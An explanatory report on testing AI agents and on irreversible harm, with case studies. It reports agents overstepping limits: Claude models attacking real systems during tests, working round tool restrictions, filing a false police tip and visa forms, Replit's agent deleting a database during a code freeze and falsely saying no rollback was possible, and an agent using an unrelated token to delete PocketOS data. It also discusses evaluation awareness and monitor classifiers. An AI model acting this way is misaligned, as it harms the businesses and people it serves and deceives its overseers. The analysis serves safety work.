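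These are limits on what an observer can guarantee. Someone with good reason to find some internal models more plausible than others could still make a good guess, and Bellot and colleagues show that knowing some of the causal structure narrows the bounds. But the shop is in a worse position than their observer, because it has a finite number of test runs and because an agent that samples its words does not always pick the option it rates highest.

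### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Unlike the other changes, it results from the test itself. Suppose the shop's agent recognises 90% of test messages as tests and never fails on those, but fails on 1% of the messages it treats as real. If it never treats a real customer's message as a test, its failure rate will be 0.1% under test and 1% in use. The agent would have a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. If it did, the shop would claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of requests fail.

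Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so testers can't conclude that it hasn't noticed just because its reasoning doesn't say so. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would otherwise. To show that recognition changes behaviour, an experimenter has to vary the evidence that the model is being tested while keeping the task the same.

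*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic later changed parts of one transcript so that the situation looked less like a simulation. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore cannot fully explain its conduct.

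The models did not all respond in the same way. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one stopped when it realised that the system it had reached was not part of the exercise. There is too little evidence to say how often such a realisation leads a model to stop. Anthropic considers it unlikely that a model would compromise real systems in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed it to carry out a cyberattack.

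These accidents also involve the opposite error from the one in the shop's example. The models had been told that real systems were simulated, and some acted on that basis. People usually worry instead that a model will recognise a test and behave better in it than it would in use. An agent that has spent much of its training in simulations could mistake a real system for a simulated one even if nobody told it that the system was simulated.

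The test environment can affect a model's behaviour even when the model does not recognise it as a test. Kozachek and Srivastava gave agents built on ten models, most of them older, instructions such as "Do what you want." In each of 1,800 runs, the agent worked in a folder of realistic records from one of four public services, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing plans. The researchers compared these with 750 runs of the same models in a nearly empty folder.

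The clearest difference was in boundary probing, which fell from 0.87 steps per run in the empty folder to 0.34 in the realistic ones. Most of this probing was reasoning about software that the environment blocked, and few agents tried to escape. On average, the share of runs in which the agent produced a file or set itself a task was 16.0% without the records and 18.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But the share rose from 10.7% to 32.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and fell from 49.3% to 33.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

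A tester who used only the realistic folders would underestimate how much these agents probe when they find little to work on. Kozachek and Srivastava warn that deployed agents will also meet sparse conditions. Their figures depend on the exact wording of the prompts. A refund agent also has a definite job, unlike most of the agents in this comparison. When the instruction was to write a summary, the realistic content raised the completion rate from 64.8% to 83.7%.

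### Testing actions that cannot be undone

A test of how an agent handles payments is most realistic if the agent can make real ones, but then a failed test costs real money. Testers usually give the agent a simulated payment system instead. The simulation can only include behaviour that its designers thought of. If the simulated bank accepts every payment, the testers will never see what the agent does when a real bank rejects one. Making the simulation more faithful takes more work, and connecting it to live services puts real money at risk again.

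In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard. A small live test could easily have missed this behaviour, since if 9/43 were the true rate, five runs would have a 31% chance of revealing no such action.

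Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes further cases in which models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on their web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

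On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. It claimed to recall seeing someone nearby who matched "the description", although the site contained no description of the killer. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions".

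The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event, and called the delay "unacceptable".

*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that, in other runs, Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after practice environments failed to load. One dated from May and nineteen from August, and none had been processed when they were discovered, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic classes most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task as given works round a restriction instead of stopping.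 An agent would have no reason to do this in a test where every page loads and every tool works.

A shop cannot learn from the October report how common such actions are because, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, it gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts that Anthropic reviewed. For the September report, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that also had internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely. This second search found the same four cybersecurity incidents and no others as severe. Nobody had counted the real break-ins in the test records as failures until these searches.

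Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one tool, a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Rijo reports that Anthropic said its new tooling blocked every case in the October report. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. While access is off, its evaluations can do less damage but can also reveal less about how the models treat live websites.

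### Retesting, shadow running and staged release

The most obvious remedy for updates is to retest the agent after every change, which the shop could afford to do. The shop would need to know when something has changed, which is harder with a rented model. It would also need to add new kinds of request to the test as customers start sending them, because the original test can only confirm that the new agent handles last September's messages.

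The test should also resemble the setting where the agent will be used. Kozachek and Srivastava found that a model's tendency to read the records in the nearly empty folder did little to predict whether it would read them in the realistic ones. Their university used the realistic tests to choose a model for advising applicants. It chose Mistral Small, one of the least productive of the ten, because none of the files it wrote in the tests contradicted the records or consisted of filler.

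Shadow running uses real requests. The agent receives each customer's message and proposes an action, but the software only records the proposal, and an employee decides what to do. This removes the difference between test messages and current customers, and gives the model fewer clues that it is in a test. The agent also can't pay anyone by mistake. Since employees handle every request anyway, the shop can compare their decisions with the agent's automatically and review only the disagreements. If the agent disagreed on 3% of 10,000 daily requests, the shop would have 300 a day to check. It would still miss cases where the employee and the agent made the same mistake.

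The method works best when a task needs only one proposed action. In a longer task, the agent's second step depends on the result of its first. If the first step was a payment that never happened, the software must either stop the run or invent a result, which turns the rest of the run into a simulation. Fraudsters also have little reason to refine an attack on an agent that cannot pay them. An agent that is only meant to read can still send out data through its search and browsing tools, so the shop would have to prevent that too.

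In a staged release, the agent acts, but at first only for a few users. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models first to selected partners. Partners may use a model differently from the public, so success with them does not rule out distribution shift. A shop could reduce this problem by releasing its agent first to a random 1% of its customers.

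How much this helps depends on how quickly someone notices a failure. Suppose the agent gets 0.3% of refund requests wrong and the shop takes 81 days to find out, as long as the Philadelphia police took to learn about the false tip. In that time, the agent would make about 2,430 mistakes if it handled all 10,000 requests a day, but about 24 if it handled 1% of them. A failure that affects one request in 100,000 would occur on average once in 1,000 days at the 1% stage, so the shop would probably approve the agent for full release long before seeing it. After full release, the failure would occur on average once every ten days.

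For most refunds, that risk is acceptable. But if the agent can delete the customer database, limiting it to 1% of customers only makes a deletion less likely on any given day. A single request from that 1% could still erase everyone's records.

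## Why does the risk rise when an agent can pay, write and send?

When an agent can only answer questions, its mistakes mostly do harm after a person acts on them. An employee who asks how to remove one customer's record, and gets a command that would delete everyone's, can read it before running it. An agent with write access to the database runs the command itself. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a nearly identical case from a Microsoft catalogue of agent failures, in which an agent asked to "get rid of" a specific record deletes the whole table.

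Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call a chatbot's mistakes informational and an agent's mistakes operational. They add that an early irreversible step limits what the agent can correct later. If the shop's agent sends a replacement vase to the wrong address in step three, finding the right address in step five won't bring the parcel back.

A busy employee may run a suggested command without reading it, but even a careless reader catches some errors. When an agent acts alone, no one checks the command before it runs.

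### A simple model of the loss

Suppose an agent takes $N$ actions and gets a fraction $e$ of them wrong. Each error costs $\ell$ on average before anyone tries to put it right, and the shop never gets back a share $u$ of that cost. Then

$$\text{expected unrecovered loss} = N \times e \times \ell \times u$$

Tests before release mainly help estimate $e$. The table below uses invented figures for three jobs, all with an error rate of 0.3%, about the highest rate compatible with 1,000 clean test runs.

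| Job | Actions | Errors | Loss per error | Share not recovered | Expected unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up orders | 10,000 | 30 | $1 | 100% | $30 |
| Issuing refunds | 10,000 | 30 | $40 | 50% | $600 |
| Paying suppliers | 10,000 | 30 | $2,000 | 80% | $48,000 |

A wrong lookup costs about a dollar of staff time, because the customer writes in again. The expected loss from supplier payments is 1,600 times as high as from lookups, although the agent is equally reliable at both jobs.

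Multiplying the two averages $\ell$ and $u$ is accurate only if large losses are as easy to recover as small ones. Suppose half of the wrong payments are for $100 and are fully recovered, and the other half are for $3,900 and are never recovered. The average wrong payment is $2,000 and the average share lost is 50%, so the formula gives a loss of $1,000 per error, but the true figure is $1,950. A careful shop would estimate the unrecovered loss separately for each size of payment.

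Two agents can also have the same average loss even if only one of them risks a very large transfer. For example, one agent might lose $40 on 0.3% of payments, while another makes no small mistakes but loses $1.2 million on one payment in ten million. Both lose an average of 12 cents per payment. At 10,000 payments a day, the first agent costs the shop close to $438,000 every year, a loss the shop can plan for. The second costs nothing in about 69% of years, but in roughly one year in twenty it makes at least two errors and loses $2.4 million or more. A test of 1,000 payments would almost certainly miss the second agent's fault.

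Insurers charge for this kind of risk. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a premium that adds a charge based on the average of the worst 5% of outcomes to the expected loss. This premium depends on the period over which the insurer counts outcomes. If the insurer assessed each payment separately, the two agents above would get the same premium, because both kinds of error are much rarer than 5%. Their premiums would differ only if the insurer compared whole years.

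### Damage before anyone stops it

When an error repeats, the total damage is roughly the damage per action multiplied by the number of actions per hour and the hours until someone notices and stops it. Suppose a mistake in the refund policy adds $20 to every refund, and someone notices after four hours. An employee who handles ten refunds an hour would have overpaid $800. The agent, which handles about 417 an hour, would have overpaid about $33,000.

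The comparison is a little unfair, since the shop would need about 42 such employees to match the agent, and they would do the same damage if they all applied the wrong policy. But one of them might well question the policy. People also tend to misread instructions individually, while every copy of an agent has the same model and instructions.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered exposure in a day. When a supplier's prices rise, buying immediately looks sensible to all of the agents. Every order is within its agent's limits, yet the agents' combined exposure averages 2.4 times what the company can tolerate. With a thousand agents, it is 48 times.

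The simulation also includes an emergency stop that halts all the agents once observed losses reach the tolerated amount. If losses are observed instantly, they end at 1.03 times that amount. If they are observed fifty time steps late, they end at 2.2 times, which is hardly better than having no stop, because the burst of buying also lasts fifty steps and most of the orders have gone out before the stop takes effect. The figures depend on Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's choices, such as an average recovery of 75%, but any stop that waits for evidence of loss has this weakness.

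### Degrees of reversibility

How much is recovered depends on what kind of action went wrong. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action. This report adds the examples from the shop.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Looking up a delivery date |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
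| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Cancelling an unsent parcel for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside body, or unlimited effort | Locking a colleague out of an account |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work | Emailing customers' addresses to a stranger |

An action counts as restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A log of the old values would satisfy only the first condition.

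Other classifications define irreversible actions differently. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an effect irreversible if the agent's software cannot restore the earlier state on its own. A mistaken refund would therefore count as irreversible even if the customer willingly sent the money back. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve types of action, from reading records to creating further agents. It rates drafts as fully reversible, internal notes as reversible, and payments and regulatory filings as irreversible. These labels are useful warnings, but they hide large differences between payments.

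An organisation may also be unable to undo an action even when it can restore the data. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a company's IT systems without waiting for the approval board. An employee can reset the database field, but nobody can supply the missing authorisation afterwards.

### Payments

If an agent pays $400 instead of $40, the chance of getting the $360 back depends heavily on the payment method.

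A buyer who paid by card can dispute the charge through the bank that issued the card. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability*, published by Chargeflow, a company that manages such disputes for merchants, reports that purchases by agents follow the ordinary rules for online card payments. Under those rules, a successful dispute shifts the loss from the buyer to the merchant, unless the payment went through an authenticated process that moves liability for fraud to the card issuer.

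It is unclear whether a buyer could win a dispute by arguing that the agent bought the wrong thing. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026) report in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* that Visa released a framework for payments by agents on 18 April 2026. The software company TinyFish quotes Visa's rules as making the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", and adds that neither Visa nor Mastercard has a dispute category for agents. Chargeflow finds that Visa's October 2026 rules also make cardholders responsible for registered agent providers, but include no procedure for disputes about them. A buyer could presumably still dispute goods that never arrived, but would have weaker grounds for disputing an order that the agent placed by mistake.

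Card disputes also exist for buyers. They would not help the shop recover a refund that its own agent had made too large.

Instant bank transfers are harder to recover. The two main US systems are FedNow, run by the Federal Reserve, and the privately run Real-Time Payments network. In *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account number?*, Visions Federal Credit Union warns customers that payments through both are "final and irrevocable", with no guarantee of recovering money sent to a wrong account. The Federal Reserve's proposed rules for FedNow (Federal Register, 2021) required the recipient's bank to make the money available immediately after accepting the payment, so the recipient may have spent it before the sender notices the mistake.

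There are small exceptions. The Federal Reserve Banks' *Operating Circular No. 8* (2022) lets a receiving bank respond that it will take in a payment but decide later whether to accept or reject it, with a target deadline of midnight on the next business day. Only the receiving bank can choose to do this. The Federal Reserve Banks' FedNow operating procedures (2024) include separate messages for requesting a return and making one, so the sender's bank can ask for the $360 back, but its request does not reverse the payment.

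A bank might have to compensate its customer for a payment that it cannot reverse, so whether a payment is final does not determine who bears the loss. In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, protect consumers against unauthorised transfers. The act prevails where it conflicts with FedNow's rules, according to the copy of those rules on CustomsMobile. A consumer who tells the bank about a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft is liable for at most $50, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* explains.

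That protection probably does not cover a consumer who chose to use an agent. The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), explains that the law presumes a transfer is authorised when the consumer gave the agent payment credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. CBA, the trade association for US retail banks, likewise argues that the consumer may be liable. Both treat an AI agent like a person to whom the consumer has given a card or payment credentials.

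Goodwin considers disputes between users and their banks largely settled and sees the real risk in disputes between users and the companies that supply the agents. But another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), warns that banks "may unwittingly find themselves underwriting the risk" of agents' mistakes. A representative of the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group, told Congress that questions about unauthorised payments by agents were only beginning to receive attention, according to a transcript from Rep. Foster's office.

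The shop would have less protection than a consumer, because Regulation E covers consumer accounts. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) notes that the EU's new product liability directive, which member states must implement by December 2026, treats AI systems as products but does not cover money lost solely through a payment error. The UK has no liability regime specific to AI.

On a public blockchain, there is usually no bank or card network that can reverse a transfer. Once the blockchain has confirmed it, the sender can generally recover the funds only if the recipient agrees to return them, and the sender may not know who the recipient is. Agents already make such transfers. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) reports 108 operations that an agent system carried out on real wallets, but it has no comparison group to show how safe the system was.

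In the loss model, the same $360 error could therefore have a small $u$ if a consumer has a valid card dispute, and a $u$ near 1 if the money went to a stranger by blockchain transfer.

### Writes

Restoring a backup can undo an agent's changes to files and databases, but it also erases everyone else's work since the backup was made. If the agent corrupts the shop's order records at 9 a.m. and someone notices at 3 p.m., restoring the midnight backup would erase fifteen hours of correct work, or about 6,250 requests.

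Waghmare and Sufi ran a small test of undoing an agent's file edit. The agent's tool edited a file, and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy returned the file exactly to its original state, which erased the second writer's work. A method that compared the saved copy, the agent's edit and the current file removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the second writer had changed the same line, this method stopped without changing the file, so a person would have to decide.

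The same problem appeared in a database. If an agent had created a table and someone else had added a row to it, deleting the table to undo the agent's action also erased that row. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a test that compared only those two states would have recorded a perfect recovery.

An undo command may also not fully reverse an action. Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, has a documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes). In Waghmare and Sufi's tests it normally worked, but when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, undoing it restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress. One database tool made each change permanent before reporting back to the agent, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo. The tests covered a few deliberately chosen cases, so they don't show how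 often recovery fails in general.

Other records may already depend on a wrong record by the time someone corrects it. If the agent enters the wrong address for a customer, the warehouse prints a label from it, the courier collects the parcel and the accounts system calculates tax for the wrong region. Correcting the address doesn't reprint the label, recall the parcel or recalculate the tax. The agent may also read its own wrong entry the next day and treat it as fact.

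Duplicate actions are a more mundane problem. Suppose an agent requests a $40 refund, the payment goes through, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives only a timeout, which looks the same whether the payment succeeded or failed. If it tries again, it may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the customer may get nothing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call this a verification gap and recommend one limited check before the agent continues or hands the case to a person. The check may be inconclusive because a change can take time to show up.

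If one refund in 1,000 succeeds without a confirmation and the agent always retries, the shop will make about ten duplicate refunds and lose up to $400 a day. Tests would not reveal this if the simulated payment system always confirmed successful refunds.

The standard way to prevent duplicate payments is to attach a unique reference, known as an idempotency key, to each intended payment. The payment system pays only once for each reference, however many times the request arrives. With an agent, ordinary code should create the reference, for instance from the order number and the complaint, because if the model made up a new one for each attempt, the payment system would process each attempt as a separate payment. The reference also fails to prevent a duplicate if the agent reacts to the timeout by trying something else, such as giving the customer $40 of store credit through another tool.

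### Data sent to others

A backup cannot reverse a disclosure. If the agent emails a customer list to the wrong person, the shop still has its own copy, but someone else now has one too. Some email systems can remove the message from the recipient's inbox, but the recipient may already have read, saved or forwarded it. The shop usually cannot check how many copies exist.

Some disclosures allow a compensating action. If the agent reveals a password, the shop can change it so that the leaked one no longer works, though somebody may already have used it. A customer can't replace a leaked medical history.

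The size of the loss also depends little on the number of actions. One email can leak one address or the records of 100,000 customers, and either counts as one error in a test. For payments, the account balance at least limits the direct loss.

### How many actions are irreversible?

Most agent actions appear to be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface for developers. Claude classified each call from its context. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all the calls.

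With a sample this large, chance hardly affects the 0.8% figure, but classification errors could. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but for privacy reasons its staff could not inspect the underlying calls by hand. Claude also could not always tell whether an action was real or simulated. The sample covers only one provider, in late 2025 and early 2026, and gives more weight to jobs with many steps, such as programming, where repeated edits to files are common. An agent that answers customers probably has a higher share of irreversible actions.

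Even when only a small share of calls are irreversible, a large share of runs can also include one. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible and they were spread evenly, 27% of 40-step runs would include at least one. They are surely not spread evenly, so the true figure is probably lower, but Anthropic could not link calls into complete runs to measure it.

A small share of calls can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose errors are equally likely in every call, and an average error costs $1 if the action is reversible and $1,000 if it is not. Irreversible actions that make up 0.8% of calls would then account for 89% of the expected loss.

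Newer figures describe the tools available to agents, not the actions they take. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Public MCP servers (packages of one or more tools) that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. These figures may overstate the growth in risk, because a download does not show that any agent used the tool, and "changing something" includes editing a file.

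In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi applied their five classes to 536 MCP tools, putting 62% in the class with no effect and 21.5% in the irreversible class. Of the 203 tools that change or disclose something, 57% were irreversible. The labels are drafts, and the line between classes is uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI model, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The figures are compatible with Anthropic's, because agents may use a file-editing tool hundreds of times for every email they send.

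### Is reading harmless?

An agent with read-only access seems safe because it can look things up but not act on them. Xu and colleagues make this assumption in their risk score, which multiplies several factors for each action, such as how much the action could affect, by its irreversibility. They set irreversibility to zero for reading, so a read-only action "cannot generate claimable loss" whatever the other factors are.

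This rule may work for an insurance contract, which can define what counts as a claim, but it describes the harm poorly. If the shop's agent looks up the wrong order and tells a customer someone else's address, it has changed no record and paid nobody, but the disclosure is permanent. It would be permanent even if the agent had no tools for sending messages and wrote the address in its reply. The customer cannot unlearn a stranger's address the way they could disregard a wrong delivery date, so the distinction between answers and actions does not hold when the answer contains private information.

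Anthropic's risk scores also show that irreversibility and potential harm do not always go together. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude gave an average of 4.4 to a group of calls that retrieved patients' medical records, and 2.2 to a group that traded cryptocurrency automatically. The scores are rough, and some of the trades may have been simulated.

Browsing tools can also send data out, since an attacker can trick an agent into adding private data to the address of a page it opens. Waghmare and Sufi examined recordings of agents under attack and found 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the action responsible. A rule that flagged only tools that write would have caught 18 of them. To catch the other 11, the rule also had to treat visits to web pages as possible leaks. The recordings come from test environments and a single older model, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

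Labels can also mislead about what a tool or command can do. A browser tool for finding text had an option to save its results to a file, and a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, can call a function that changes data.

Reading mistakes also cause many of the wrong actions. An agent that confuses order A173 with A137 and then pays the wrong customer made its error during the lookup. In the loss model, a wrong lookup cost $1 because a customer noticed it. If the result goes straight into a payment, the same mistake costs the amount of the payment.

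### When the rise is sharp

Giving an agent more permissions doesn't always increase the risk by much. Letting a shop's agent add internal notes, or issue refunds that ordinary code caps at $40, raises the expected loss roughly in proportion to the number of actions. Each error is small, and the shop can find and correct many of them before they add up.

The risk rises sharply when a single call can cause a large loss that can't be recovered, such as an instant transfer with no limit on the amount or the deletion of records that have no backup. It can also rise sharply when an agent gains a new permission on top of an old one. An agent that can read a shop's whole customer database but can't contact outsiders can disclose little, as can one that sends emails but sees only one order at a time. An agent that can both read the whole database and send emails can disclose every customer's details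 in a single wrong message.

General-purpose tools make such combinations hard to notice. Stein found that much of the growth in tools that take actions came from tools that control a web browser or an entire computer. If a shop gives its agent a browser to check delivery times, the agent can also send messages and make payments on any website where the browser is logged in.

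## What has happened when deployed agents caused damage that was hard to undo?

Deployed agents have made purchases nobody approved and deleted databases that businesses were using. The severity of the damage depended on what the agent did, what its permissions allowed, and whether a usable copy of the data existed. The three best-documented cases each have a first-hand account and a response from a company involved. Two later reports, from autumn 2026, have much weaker evidence.

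### An unapproved grocery order

In 2025, the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler tried Operator, an OpenAI agent that works through its own web browser. In an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, he describes asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. To compare prices, Operator needed his logins for grocery services, which also let it use the credit cards saved there.

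Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then switched its search to the delivery service Instacart. Fowler walked away from the computer while it worked. A few minutes later, Fowler's phone showed a purchase alert. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and the tip and fees brought the total to $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Operator reported a total of $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees.

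Fowler's article mentions no refund. OpenAI acknowledged to Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which required it to ask before buying anything.

OpenAI's tests had already revealed this kind of failure. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a trial of the model, without safeguards, on 100 prompts like those OpenAI expected from users. The model made 13 mistakes. Five of these mistakes were potentially serious or difficult to reverse completely. In one, for example, the model emailed the wrong person, and in another it ordered the wrong item of food. OpenAI then had the model ask for confirmation before such actions. In a test on 607 tasks, it asked 92% of the times it should have.

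The test gave a reasonable estimate that Operator would skip about one required confirmation in twelve, but it could not show in advance that Operator would skip the one for Fowler's egg order.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building a web app around a database of business contacts. He used Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. According to SaaStr's retrospective, the agent deleted the live database nine days into the work.

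Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to show every proposed change before making it. But the agent had direct access to the live data, because Replit apps then used one database for development and live operation. After some queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

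The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says Replit recovered it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He also said users could restore a project with one click, and promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Replit's current documentation describes separate databases for development and live use.

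The Stack faulted Lemkin for believing the agent about the rollback. Lemkin largely accepted the criticism and told Fortune that he would challenge the agent's claim next time. SaaStr asked "Our fault?" about the shared database in its retrospective, and said the team had never imagined that it would be shared.

A realistic test would probably have caught the agent ignoring a freeze. SaaStr describes repeated unauthorised changes during freezes, so a tester who ran a few long sessions with the same instruction should have seen some. The deletion may have been much rarer. The shared database was the easiest problem to find, since anyone who checked the configuration could have seen it without running the agent.

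### PocketOS and the forgotten token

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.

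The agent came across a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found the token it needed, a kind of password that programs use, in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the live database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The mismatched credential prompted the agent to look for a fix. A separate token, which Crane had created for adding and removing web domains, made the deletion possible. Crane and Railway agree that the agent found a stored token and used it, but they disagree about whether the token needed to be so powerful. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account and that customers couldn't limit it. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*,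 lists narrower tokens for a single workspace or project, and says that this one had the broadest scope available. Railway is presumably right about which tokens it offered. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, which supports Crane's complaint that there was no warning.

Reports also differ on what PocketOS lost. When Crane wrote about the deletion, about 30 hours after it happened, the latest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, so they appeared to have been deleted with it. Customers were arriving to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent a day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

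On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had since recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab says Railway recovered all of it. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, but Abdelwahab does not say exactly how it recovered this database. Because PocketOS needed its host's help to get the data back, the deletion was hard to recover from rather than irreversible in the classes that Waghmare and Sufi propose. The outage and the days of manual work were still losses.

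Some sources still repeat the early account of the PocketOS deletion, from before the data was recovered. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". Halamish and Tokarev (2026) wrote in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a month after the recovery, that some recent data was permanently lost. Other sources do report the recovery. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* mentions that Railway helped recover the data. Mallett (2026) also reports the recovery in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, but wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor, when it only supplied the model.

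The agent's reason for the deletion is less certain than the deletion itself. When Crane asked afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its rules against destructive commands. Futurism points out that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis, so it isn't wholly reliable. The deletion request is much better evidence, because both Crane and Railway published it. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

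Crane quotes Railway's chief executive as replying, "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes such evals, or tests, for Railway's own agent, which stages destructive changes for a person to review. Those tests could not have caught this request, because Cursor's agent bypassed that system and sent it directly to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands.

To reproduce the failure, a tester at PocketOS would have needed a mismatched credential, a powerful token in an unrelated file and a simulated host that carried out deletions. But a tester who thought to include the token would already have known it was in that file, and could have removed it without running a test.

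### Two reports with weaker evidence

In September 2026, a developer claimed that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* attributes the story to an anonymous Reddit post that its writer has since deleted. The speed, about 468 files a second, is plausible for an ordinary deletion command. But the post is too little evidence to say what permissions the agent had, whether it caused the loss or whether the developer got the files back.

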